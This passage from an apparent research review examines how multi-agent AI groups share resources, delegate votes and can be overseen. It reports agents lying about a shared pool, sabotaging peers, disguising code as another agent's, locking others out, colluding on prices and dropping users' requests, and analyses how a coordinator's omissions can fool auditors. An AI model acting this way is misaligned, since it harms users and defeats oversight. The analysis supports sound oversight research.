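GPT-5's groups, by contrast, lasted all twelve rounds with a boss but only 3.8 on average with a king, and the average payoff per agent fell from $235 to $46. The peasants also contributed to this result, taking more than a fair share in 64% of their turns, compared with 8% for GPT-5's citizens. Borah found that the peasants often reasoned that cooperation was pointless if the king could take everything.

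Most models could identify the sustainable choice. In a separate test, the six main models preferred a sustainable strategy to immediate gain in 92% to 96% of cases. GPT-4o-mini correctly answered every question about how much an agent could sustainably take, yet when it played the king, it took 96% of what the peasants left and ended every run in the first round.

The prompts may be partly responsible for the collapses. They included the formula for an agent's payoff "this month", but no instruction to maximise its total over the twelve rounds. Kings also read that they could take everything if they chose. A clear long-term goal might therefore prevent many of the collapses. The words "king" and "peasant" probably mattered less, since replacing them with neutral labels made little difference for GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

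The exact percentages deserve little weight. Borah used the setting that makes a model's answers most predictable, and several models behaved identically in all five runs, so their five runs provide little more evidence than one. Many of the models are also old. The table doesn't suggest that newer models share better, since GPT-4o did better than GPT-5.

### When a powerful agent saves the group

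A king can also help the group, because an agent that acts last, with full information, can make up for other agents' mistakes. With Gemini 3.1 Flash, the peasants took more than a fair share in every round, but the pool survived because the king took less. If three peasants take $18 each, for example, a king that takes only $6 keeps the total at $60. Citizens can't make this correction within a round, because they all choose at the same time.

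However, this depends entirely on the king's restraint. Groups with a Gemini king lasted only three rounds when the king could also lie about the size of the pool.

Limiting what the leader can take makes the outcome depend less on the leader's character. For the six main models, groups survived an average of 8.2 rounds with a boss and 4.5 with a king. In 30 paired comparisons, the boss's group lasted longer in 22 and the king's in one, with seven ties. The boss could still see what everyone had taken and act last, so it kept most of the advantages of a central position, but it could not destroy the pool alone in one move.

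### What human kings did

SovSim adapts *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011), an experiment in which groups of four undergraduates played with the same payoffs, but for only one round. Nine groups had equal members, eight had a boss and 19 had a king. Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups with equal members. Having a boss made no detectable difference, but with so few groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

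The peasants took about $16.60 each, which left about $70. The kings took about $48 of that on average, or 69%. In a single round, a purely selfish king would take everything, so these kings showed some restraint.

Borah reports that human kings took only $18.16 and that GPT-4o came closest to them, with $17.40 in the first round. This seems to misread the human data. Cox and colleagues plot $30 minus the amount taken, so $18.16 is what kings took beyond the ordinary limit of $30. GPT-4o's king was much more restrained, taking 21% of what was left, but it had eleven more rounds to protect and the human kings had none.

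Kings took far less when the shared money came from voluntary contributions. In another version of the game, each person started with $10 and could put some of it into a group fund, which tripled it. The possible payoffs were the same, and the king could again take whatever the others had left in the fund. On average, kings took 63 cents from the fund, compared with $18.16 on the same scale in the common-pool game. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A contribution makes the king better off than at the start, while even a restrained withdrawal from a common pool leaves less for the king. The same formal power can therefore do more or less damage depending on who owned the resource at the start, at least among people.

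### Can the others answer back?

In both experiments, the peasants could not talk to each other, punish the king or replace it. They could only respond by taking more for themselves before the king's turn, which made things worse for the group. Human peasants left significantly less in the pool than citizens did.

Some models reacted like this even to a boss, although a boss can't take more than anyone else. GPT-4o-mini's citizens never took more than a fair share, but its workers took more in 59% of their turns. An advantage in position can damage cooperation even before the leader abuses it.

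Recognising a king's lies isn't enough to keep a group going either. Across the six main models, kings misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually by making it look smaller. The prompt allowed them to announce any figure, so this doesn't show that they would lie without permission. In a separate test, o4-mini recognised every false announcement, but its groups still lasted only 1.2 rounds on average. Peasants who know the truth can change how much they take, but they can't limit what the king takes afterwards.

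The king's lying mainly made payoffs more unequal. Groups with a lying king did not collapse significantly sooner than groups with an honest one, but the Gini coefficient of their payoffs was 0.21 rather than 0.11. Checking only whether the pool survived would miss most of this effect.

A leader's advantage may not last if agents can turn to someone else. On the OpenAI message board, the successor's share of assignments fell within days as other coordinators appeared. This can't happen in the model Golub and Jackson studied, because its agents never change whom they listen to. Golub and Jackson suggest that a society could learn well if most of its members gradually stopped listening to stubborn or insular groups.

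But agents also need to listen to the right critics, because assigning an agent to find mistakes does little good if the others focus mostly on other agents. In the networks that Zhang and Krishnamurthy studied, Verifiers had less influence than Explainers even when the Verifiers ran on the stronger model.

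## Is a collective easier to oversee with a central agent or without one?

A group of agents can do good work and still be hard to oversee. Suppose 100 agents plan a company's deliveries and an order goes missing. If a coordinator handed out all the work, an overseer can check its log to see which agent had the order and what that agent reported. If the agents divided the work among themselves, the overseer may have to piece together what happened from dozens of conversations.

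*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this scattering as a risk even when one organisation owns every agent, because no single record is complete. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) adds that decentralization makes groups robust, but even simple local rules can then produce group behaviour that is hard to predict, verify or control. A coordinator gives people a single place to monitor the group and intervene.

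A central agent is also a single point of failure. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, recommends starting with a coordinator in most cases but warns that it is a bottleneck. If one worker finds something that another needs to know, the coordinator has to notice and pass it on, and important details are often lost after several such hand-offs. The whole system also halts if the coordinator fails.

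A mistake at the centre can also spread to every other agent. Reid and colleagues cite a study of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### Does a coordinator catch errors?

The figures people cite most often in favour of a coordinator come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which compares a single agent with four kinds of team, usually of three workers. In the first, the agents worked separately and a program simply joined their answers together. In the second, they debated as peers for three rounds. In the third, a coordinator assigned work and checked the results. The fourth also had a coordinator, but the workers could talk to each other.

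The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of team, model and benchmark. The six benchmarks test web research, financial analysis, planning in Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. All teams had the same total computing budget.

| Arrangement | Trace-level error factor | Average success | Logical contradictions | Omitted context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 12.3–18.7% | 15.8–25.2% |
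| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 16.8% | 24.1% |
| Peers | 7.8 | 47.7% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 9.1% | 8.3% |
| Coordinator and peer contact | 5.1 | 45.2% | – | – |

To judge a coordinator against a group without a centre, it is fairer to compare 4.4 with the peers' 7.8 than with 17.2, because the agents behind the 17.2 figure did not communicate at all.

Kim and colleagues define the trace-level factor as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, which they estimate from records of the agents' runs. So even this comparison doesn't mean that peers made almost twice as many mistakes. The definition also makes the 17.2 hard to interpret, since agents that never communicate have no coordination that could fail. The factor did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

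The latest version also defines a task-level factor, which is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Kim and colleagues report a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give 1.18 for independent agents, 1.01 for a coordinator and 0.98 for peers, so only the independent agents clearly did worse than a single agent.

Teams with a coordinator made slightly fewer errors of specific kinds than teams of peers did. They contradicted themselves less often and left out less of the relevant context. This is decent evidence that a coordinator can catch mistakes, but their results were not more correct overall.

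Whether a coordinator helped depended on the task. In financial analysis, teams with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time and teams of peers 61%, compared with 35% for a single agent. In Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the last, teams with a coordinator succeeded 28% of the time and teams of peers 33%, compared with 57% for a single agent. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) treats central and decentralized control as two ends of a range and finds that the best point between them depends on the task.

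In one of their smaller experiments, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak coordinator did slightly better at web research than weak workers under a strong one, with models from all three companies tested. People who want a simpler, better-understood model at the centre might therefore lose less performance than they expect. But the loss can still be large. With OpenAI and Google models, teams of strong workers under a weak coordinator scored 13 and 14 percentage points below teams made up entirely of strong agents.

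### A second route for information

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest large study of faults, had agents do 100 tasks in three arrangements. In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructed a worker, whose evidence went to a verifier and then to a final decision-maker. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor delegated the task and judged the evidence itself. The "flat" arrangement kept the sequential chain but added a direct route from the worker to the decision-maker.

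The researchers then deleted, delayed, replaced or corrupted messages. The flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of the affected runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential teams and 3.2% for the hierarchical ones.

The flat teams also had a final decision-maker, so this result doesn't show that groups do better without a leader. Their advantage came from having a second copy of the evidence, sent by a separate route. When a fault occurred before the two routes separated, their success rate was within 0.7 percentage points of the other teams'. Five of the six faults in the main experiment occurred after that point, when evidence was handed off, so the overall figures mainly reflect the cases where a second route helps most.

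For people overseeing the group, the type of failure matters as well as the number. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues without any immediate sign of trouble. Their rates for the runs with complete records imply the following numbers per 1,000 runs with a fault:

| | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 946 | 947 | 321 |
| Failures with an immediate sign | 770 | 776 | 155 |
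| Silent failures | 176 | 171 | 166 |

The second route prevented most of the failures that people would have noticed, but hardly any of the silent ones. Someone who investigates only when an alarm goes off would have much less to investigate in a flat team, but would still miss about as many failures as before. Most silent failures came from messages that were still readable but had lost part of their content.

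An overseer who checks only results can also miss errors when the results are correct. In a smaller test, flat teams succeeded in every run with a fault, yet in 97.2% of those runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

A second route is useful only if it carries different information from the first. Zhou and colleagues found that forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence repeated the mistake, but going back to the original source could correct it. When the fault reached every route, no arrangement recovered.

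Two earlier findings fit this explanation. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, reports that in tests called MedSentry, errors spread most easily in groups that shared one pool of information, while decentralized groups absorbed local errors. A shared pool doesn't need a leader, but every agent that reads it depends on the same source. *ResMAS* (2026) found that groups generally tolerated faults better when they had more agents and more links between them, and that a hierarchy did better than a fully centralized group with the same prompts. Avoiding reliance on a single source is probably safer than avoiding a leader.

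### What happens among peers

If a coordinator makes a group easier to manage, appointing one should make a visible difference. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Some groups had no prescribed structure, some had prescribed types of team, and some had one agent as chief executive, and the others were told to take assignments from it.

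The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. The choice of model had a much larger effect on how well the agents combined their work. Anthropic averaged its measures of teamwork over the three prompts, so the averages don't show whether having a chief executive made the work easier to trace. But the result is a reason not to assume that an agent has authority because a prompt gives it a title.

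Groups without any authority also had problems. In another experiment, Anthropic asked three agents to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Some agents disguised their code as another agent's, so people could have blamed the wrong agent even with a complete record of what ran on the machine.

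The agents' conflicts ended in a truce in 98% of the 120 runs with the model Mythos 5, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. A truce could be good for oversight, since agents sometimes cleaned up and asked a person to intervene. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest. The losers accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for, which settled a conflict that the users should have decided.

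A full transcript of a discussion may also omit the most important fact. Anthropic gave every agent in groups of four the same evidence for a wrong choice, and gave individual members the facts that pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. This favours a central agent, provided the information reaches it. A central agent that receives only the group's consensus would be no better informed than a person reading the transcript.

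### How much can one auditor see?

Human attention is limited, so concentration might help people decide where to look. In the largest teams that Venkatesh and Cui studied, with 512 agents, the busiest 10% did 29% of the work. An auditor who checked those 51 agents would cover about three times as much work as one who checked 51 agents chosen at random, but would still miss 71% of the total.

Auditing the busiest agents helps less than it seems to, because the auditor has more steps to read for each one. Suppose the 512 agents take 5,120 steps in total. The busiest 51 take about 1,485 of them, while a random 51 take about 510. If the auditor only has time to read 510 steps, both methods cover about 10% of the steps. Choosing busy agents saves effort only if most of the effort is per agent, for example because the auditor has to learn each one's task and permissions first.

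Choosing the busiest agents also means that a harmful agent outside that group will never be audited, however often the auditor repeats the check. With a new random sample each time, the auditor has a 10% chance of picking that agent in any one audit and a 65% chance of picking it at least once in ten. The busiest agents aren't necessarily the most influential, so the agent that the others follow could easily be one of the 461 quieter ones.

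The alternative is to have a coordinator read every step and report to the auditor. Suppose 20 of the 5,120 steps contain a serious problem. An auditor who reads 510 random steps will find two of them on average. A coordinator that recognises 80% of the problems and reports them honestly will report about 16.

But if the coordinator leaves out all 20, even a careful reader can't distinguish its report from one from a group with no problems. An honest coordinator might leave them out because it caused them with a bad instruction that it still considers correct, or because it shares the workers' blind spots. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both answered a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

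An auditor who still reads 510 steps from the original records has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 omitted problems. Finding one is enough to show that the report is unreliable, though finding the rest would take much more reading. If the coordinator omits only one problem, the chance of finding it is 10%. In either case, the auditor has no chance if they have only the report, or if the coordinator chooses which steps they see or can edit the records.

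A summary can omit who was responsible for a decision, as well as other facts about it. "The team chose the cheaper supplier" may be accurate, but it omits which agent proposed the supplier, what evidence that agent had, and whether another agent objected. An auditor needs those details to correct the cause of a bad decision.

A collective can keep records of who was responsible without a central agent. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that each delegation create an explicit commitment. An agent that delegates work remains responsible to whoever gave it the work, and manages the agents below it. The method scored up to 18.7 points higher on tasks than strong centralized and decentralized alternatives, and improved the detection of failures and harm. A person could in principle trace a failed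 delivery through these commitments, though this would take more steps than reading one coordinator's log.

### Appointed coordinators and emergent leaders

An appointed coordinator is easier to oversee mainly because people know it exists. They can look up its permissions, log its assignments, and revoke its authority. In a team where the workers communicate only through the coordinator, removing it stops new assignments immediately. This helps people limit the harm a team is causing, though it is a weakness when the team needs to keep working.

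Removing the coordinator may not stop all the work it started. A worker can continue a task the coordinator assigned earlier, and may already have passed part of it to another agent. Reid and colleagues point out that agents tend to assume a request from another agent is authorised. Unless each worker checks whether the original authority is still valid, workers can keep following the coordinator's instructions after it is removed.

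Other agents may follow an emergent leader because it has useful information, a large budget or a persuasive way of writing. The leader is not listed anywhere, so people can identify it only from the agents' behaviour, and they can easily get it wrong. *OpenAI Thought It Was Testing Agents. It Had Founded an Organization* (Garicano, 2026) describes one agent in the OpenAI incident as the boss, but by METR's estimate, other agents gave out most of the assignments.

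The effect of removing an emergent leader depends on where its influence came from. If the leader was the only one with a password or a skill, the group may stall. If hundreds of agents have already copied its notes, another can take over with the same information. In the dispute over programming languages, some agents took control by locking the others out of the machine. After shutting down such an agent, people would still have to restore the others' access. But the lockout would at least be easy to trace, because changes to accounts are easier to log than persuasion.

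A group can have an appointed coordinator and still be led in practice by another agent. The coordinator might approve whatever one worker proposes, and its log would then show who approved each decision but not who effectively made it. If people replaced the coordinator, the new one might follow the same worker. Overseers therefore need to compare who has formal authority with whose proposals the other agents adopt.

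Of the three arrangements, an appointed coordinator whose records people can read independently is the easiest to oversee. An emergent leader that nobody has identified is the hardest, because it has many of the dangers of a central agent and gives people no obvious place to intervene. A group without a leader falls in between, and how hard it is to stop depends on what holds it together.

### Is a group without a centre harder to stop?

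A collective is easier to oversee with a central agent if people can only remove one agent at a time. Suppose 100 workers can communicate only through one coordinator. Removing the coordinator cuts every connection in the group. If 101 peers can all contact each other directly, removing any one of them leaves the other 100 fully connected.

Shutting down the whole group is often a better option than removing individual agents. Who controls the machines matters more than whether the agents have a leader, since a company that runs all 101 on its own servers can shut them down together either way. Reid and colleagues distinguish groups under one organisation, groups whose owners have agreed on common rules, and agents on the open internet with no governing body. A single owner can act on the whole group. With several owners, each can stop only its own agents, and on the open internet some owners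 may be unknown.

A coordinator that belongs to one of several owners only partly helps with oversight. Its owner can stop it from assigning work, but the other owners' agents can keep running and may choose a replacement. A company can also end up running a system with several owners' agents without noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built to serve human customers becomes a system of agents with different owners as soon as a customer sends an agent instead.

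Leaderless groups may also fail to stop when their work is done. Anthropic describes how agents that share a store of findings can keep responding to each other's additions without getting closer to an answer. It recommends a time limit, a rule that ends the work when nothing new turns up, or an agent whose job is to decide when the answer is good enough. Adding such an agent brings back a small amount of central authority.

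Correcting a group can be harder than shutting it down, because the agents have to keep working while they change what they do. A coordinator can send all its workers the same correction. Among peers, the correction has to reach every agent that acted on the mistake, and it may conflict with copies of the mistake that are still circulating.

Without a central agent, overseers sometimes have nothing obvious to remove. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they soon agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings. There was no leader to dismiss and there were no messages to audit, so people would have had to change the market itself to stop them.

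## Can voting and delegation rules stop one agent from dominating?

The designers of a group of agents can choose how it settles a question, such as which of two suppliers to use. They can let every agent vote, let one agent decide, or let each agent either vote or pass its vote to another. Researchers call the last option delegated voting or liquid democracy. An agent that delegates also passes on any votes it has received, so if A delegates to B and B delegates to C, C casts three votes.

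Liquid democracy is a close formal model of agents delegating decisions to agents they think are more competent, and it lets influence accumulate. The German Pirate Party adopted it for internal decisions in 2010, with more than 10,000 active users at its peak. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* that one member who held no party office collected so many delegations that, according to the magazine *Der Spiegel*, his "vote was like a decree". However, the party's most powerful delegates did not use all their power and often voted with the majority.

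### One expert among 101 voters

Suppose 101 agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because 51 or more agents are rarely wrong together. Suppose instead that one of the 101 is an expert who is right 90% of the time. If all the others delegate to it, the group is right only 90% of the time, even though every delegation went to a more competent agent.

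The results in between depend on how many of the other 100 agents delegate to the expert while the rest vote for themselves:

| Delegations to the expert | Expert's votes out of 101 | Group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 5 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 11 | 97.7% |
| 20 | 21 | 92.9% |
| 30 | 31 | 90.2% |
| 50 or more | 51 or more | 90.0% |

A few delegations to the expert help. A vote's ideal weight is proportional to the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Those odds are 9 to 1 for the expert and 1.5 to 1 for the others, so the expert should have about 5.4 times the weight of an ordinary agent. Delegation beyond that starts to do harm, well before the expert has a majority. With 31 votes, the expert already decides almost everything, because when it is wrong, 51 of the other 70 agents would have to be right to overrule it.

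### The impossibility theorem

An agent that wants to delegate to the expert may not know how many others have already done so. Anson Kahng, Simon Mackenzie and Ariel Procaccia proved that this problem has no general solution. Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues restate the theorem in *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (2025).

In their model, the agents form a network. Each agent has a competence, its probability of voting correctly, and knows which neighbours are more competent than itself by at least some fixed margin. A local mechanism is a rule that uses only this knowledge to determine whether each agent delegates and to whom. Its gain is the probability that the group decides correctly with delegation, minus the probability when everyone votes directly.

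A mechanism has positive gain if, for every large enough group size, its gain exceeds some fixed positive amount in at least one case. It does no harm if its worst possible loss shrinks to zero as groups grow, whatever the network and the competences. The theorem is that no local mechanism has both properties.

A mechanism with positive gain must sometimes delegate, so in some situation an agent delegates with a probability q above zero. Suppose that situation is having exactly one neighbour that is more competent. In a star network, where a huge number of ordinary agents are all connected to the same, more competent hub, every ordinary agent is in this situation. None of them can see that the others are too, so a fraction q of them delegate to the hub.

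If q is 20% and ordinary agents are right 60% of the time, direct voting in a very large group is almost certain to be right. With delegation, the group is wrong whenever the hub is wrong, because only 60% of the remaining 80% of votes are correct, or 48% of the total. The loss equals the hub's error rate, however large the group is. The same argument works for a smaller q if the ordinary agents' competence is closer to 50%. If the mechanism delegates only when an agent has several better neighbours, the star needs several hubs, but there is still a fixed probability that they are all wrong at once.

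The theorem shows that no local mechanism is safe in every network, but it doesn't show that delegation is usually harmful. However, AI agents are often arranged in a star, with a team of workers around a coordinator.

### What rescues delegation

Procaccia also worked on the main reply, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), which studies typical cases instead of the worst ones. Earlier versions of this research appeared as *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) and *In Defense of Liquid Democracy*, so the three papers don't independently support each other.

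They prove that the probability that delegation does harm approaches zero as the group grows, if two conditions hold. The largest number of votes that any agent holds must grow more slowly than the group, and delegation must raise the average competence behind each vote by at least a fixed amount. The first condition resembles the one Golub and Jackson found for networks of agents that average their estimates.

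The first condition limits the effect of chance. The variance of the number of correct votes depends on the sum of the squared weights. If no agent has more than C votes in a group of n, the standard deviation is at most half the square root of nC. In a group of 10,000 where nobody has more than 100 votes, the standard deviation is at most 500 votes, or 5% of the total. In a group of a million where nobody has more than 1,000, it is at most about 1.6%. Chance therefore matters less as the group grows, and the higher average competence decides the outcome.

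Berinsky and colleagues then show that three models of delegation meet both conditions:

- Every agent delegates with the same probability, always to a randomly chosen agent that is more competent.
- Less competent agents delegate more often, but choose their delegate entirely at random.
- Every agent delegates with the same probability and can choose anyone, but is more likely to choose a competent agent.

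In the second and third models, the largest number of votes held by any one agent grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. In the first model, that number grows much faster, but it still shrinks toward zero as a share of all votes.

The theorem does not apply to these models because any agent can find delegates throughout the group, so no crowd of neighbours has a single hub as its only option. The models also assume that some agents always cast their own votes, that competence varies continuously, and that agents do not favour delegates who are already popular. The last assumption is doubtful for language models, which often followed visible popularity counts in the song experiment.

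A limited choice of delegates is not always a problem. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that some local mechanisms do no harm in several kinds of network where agents have similar numbers of neighbours. They also show that if no agent is almost always right or almost always wrong, delegation is harmless when the number of delegated votes stays well below the square root of the group's size. Chance alone shifts the result of a direct vote by about that many votes, so a much smaller number of delegations rarely changes the outcome.

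All these results concern large groups, and a share of the votes that shrinks to zero as the group grows can still be large in practice. If 90% of agents delegate in the first of the three models, the most competent agent can expect about 41% of the votes in a group of 10,000 and 26% in a group of a million. The theorem guarantees nothing for a committee of 20 agents.

### How people delegate

Berinsky and colleagues also tested delegation with 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50, whose members already knew each other. For each topic, such as landmarks or football results, participants either answered eight yes-or-no questions or named someone to answer for them. Those who delegated later answered the same questions themselves, so the researchers could compare delegated and direct voting for the same people.

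Participants delegated a little under half the time. Less competent people delegated more often, and competent people were more likely to receive delegations. Delegated voting was more accurate overall. Signs of concentrated power appeared in only one of 32 votes, but in one experiment a single participant received more than half of the votes.

Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result in *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*. Participants were strangers online, in groups of 5, 15 or 125, and knew that a fifth of each group were experts. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, participants delegated two to three times as often as theory recommends, and delegated voting did worse than majority voting in both experiments. Mooers and colleagues explain that a group should delegate sparingly even when it correctly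 identifies its experts, because each delegation removes an independent source of information.

The two studies differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference matters most. But the 101-agent example shows the risk of delegating too much to known experts, and agents that can look up each other's benchmark scores would face a similar risk.

### Two acceptable delegates instead of one

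Gölz and colleagues propose that each delegating agent name two agents it would accept. A central program then chooses between them so that the largest number of votes held by any one agent is as small as possible.

They measure the benefit by modelling a group that agents join one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability d and otherwise votes. If it delegates, it chooses among the agents already there, and an exponent γ sets how strongly it favours those that others have already chosen. γ plays the same role as β in the models of reinforced choice.

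The proofs assume that γ is 0, so newcomers choose at random. With one option per delegator, the expected largest number of votes held by any one agent grows at least in proportion to t^d, where t is the number of agents. With two options and good routing, the largest number is very likely to be at most log₂(ln t) plus a constant.

| Agents | One option, half delegate | One option, 90% delegate | Two options: log₂(ln t) |
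|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 66 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 113 | 4,139 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,128 | 261,000 | 3.8 |

The one-option columns give the first agent's expected votes, so the largest holder's expected total is at least as high. The last column omits the constant, so it shows only how the largest total grows, not its size. From a hundred agents to a million, that total rises by only one or two votes.

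With one option, votes become concentrated even though newcomers choose at random, for the same reason that large cascades of claims outgrow small ones. A newcomer that picks any agent whose vote counts toward a total adds its own vote to that total, so an agent holding 100 votes is 100 times as likely to gain the next vote as an agent holding only its own.

A second option helps so much because a heavily backed agent gains a vote only if both options lead to heavily backed agents. Suppose 10% of votes go to such agents. A newcomer with one option adds to their total 10% of the time, but with two options has to do so only 1% of the time. Few agents therefore reach the next level, and a newcomer is even less likely to have two options that both lead there. The proportion roughly squares at each step, from 10% to 1%, 0.01% and 0.000001%, so in a group of a million, almost no agent gets further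 than that.

Finding the best possible routing is computationally hard, but a simple rule does nearly as well in simulations. For each of the two options, the program finds the agent that would finally cast the vote, then picks the option whose final voter holds fewer votes. Choosing between the options at random brings no benefit, so someone has to keep track of the totals. This puts the routing program in a central position too, but people can check its work by recalculating the choices from the list of options.

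The exponent γ sets how strongly delegators favour popular candidates. In simulations with up to 5,000 agents, the improvement was nearly as large for values of γ up to 1. Giving delegators a third option added little. At a γ of 2 the benefit disappeared, because 99% of delegators named the same agent twice. Requiring two different names would prevent that, though everyone might then name the same two agents. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026), which uses the same model, notes that nobody has measured γ in a real delegation network.

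Routing limits how many votes an agent can hold but doesn't by itself make the group's decisions more accurate. It improves accuracy if both agents named by the delegating agent are more competent than it is, because the group then gets better votes without giving any one agent too many.

Agents could also split their votes among several delegates. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) shows that splitting makes it possible to identify the most accurate pattern of delegation for a group, which is not possible when each vote goes to a single delegate. Gölz and colleagues found that splitting barely reduced the most votes any one agent held, compared with delegating whole votes. They prefer whole votes because each delegator then has one representative to hold to account. Whole votes also help human overseers, who can trace each vote to the agent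 that cast it.

### Caps on delegated votes

A more direct rule caps the number of votes any agent can hold. In the example with 101 agents, a cap of 11 would keep the group's accuracy at 97.7% or higher no matter how many agents wanted to delegate to the expert, as long as the rest voted on their own judgement.

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved that a cap on delegation can give a mechanism both positive gain and "do no harm", but the cap has to grow more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the group's size. For a million agents, that square root is only 3.7. The cap is this strict because it has to work in every network. Enforcing it also requires a central authority to monitor delegations, so the mechanism is no longer local.

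Gölz and colleagues object that agents can evade any cap by copying a delegate's ballot. Suppose 50 agents want to follow the expert and the cap is 11. Ten of them delegate, and the other 40 ask the expert how it will vote and vote the same way. Officially, no agent holds more than 11 of the 101 votes, yet the expert controls 51 and the group's accuracy is back at 90%. A Banzhaf index calculated from the recorded delegations would understate the expert's power, because the calculation assumes that the 40 vote independently. An AI agent needs only a single message to copy a ballot, and a delegate could also evade the cap by registering false identities.

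A cap can therefore make oversight harder, since without one the 50 delegations would at least appear in the record. The proposal to let agents name two delegates avoids some of this problem because it is voluntary. An agent that is happy with either delegate has no reason to work around the routing, but one that insists on the expert can still name only the expert.

### When the voters share a model

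Berinsky and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independent votes is unrealistic. Agents that run on the same or similar models often make the same mistakes.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the variance of the share of correct votes when any two agents' results have a correlation of ρ. The formula implies that N agents are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine language models that judged the same items, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

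*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives how correlation between agents limits the accuracy of majority voting. In its model, each agent has a hidden score for every question and answers wrongly if the score is too low. If agents are right 60% of the time and their scores are independent, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right. If the scores have a correlation of 0.1, the majority's accuracy levels off at 79% as the group grows, and at a correlation of 0.5 it levels off at 64%.

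Delegating to an expert that is right 90% of the time is a bad choice for 101 independent agents but a good one for 101 near-copies, because the copies have little independent information to lose. The expert must be better informed than the copies, though. The group gains nothing by delegating to another copy that only sounds confident.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the researchers could identify the best model only because they had the correct answers, which a group facing a new question does not have.

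Designers can look for voters that make different mistakes, but the gains so far are modest. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was less than one per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and 4.3 per 100 on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100. Greater diversity may also be hard to combine with high ability. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

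Votes from a single model can be useful, because its reasoning can go wrong in different places when it answers the same question several times. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a gain of 17.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems from taking the most common of a model's answers, but adds that the benefit shrinks as the model improves.

### Delegation among language models

In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) tested a form of liquid democracy on a language model's answers. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answer each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions 128 times, and divided the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight. Each group acted as one voter and supported its most common answer. The more its eight answers agreed, the more of its vote the group kept. It passed the rest to groups whose written reasoning resembled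 its own, and they passed on part of what they received in the same way, until every fraction of a vote counted toward an answer.

Delegation was right on 42.2% of the questions, compared with 40.7% for a simple majority and 35.8% for the best single voter. At least one of the 16 voters was right on 44.7%, which is the most that any method of choosing among their answers could have scored. On the 8,099 questions where the voters were not nearly unanimous, delegation corrected a wrong majority answer 366 times and overturned a correct one 185 times.

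The whole gain came from having unsure voters keep less of their vote. Adding extra weight for voters that seemed more reliable brought no improvement and reduced accuracy in 11 of 25 configurations. A confident minority could outvote an unsure majority. On one philosophy question, 10 of the 16 voters chose the wrong answer, but enough of their weight moved to the other 6 to reverse the result.

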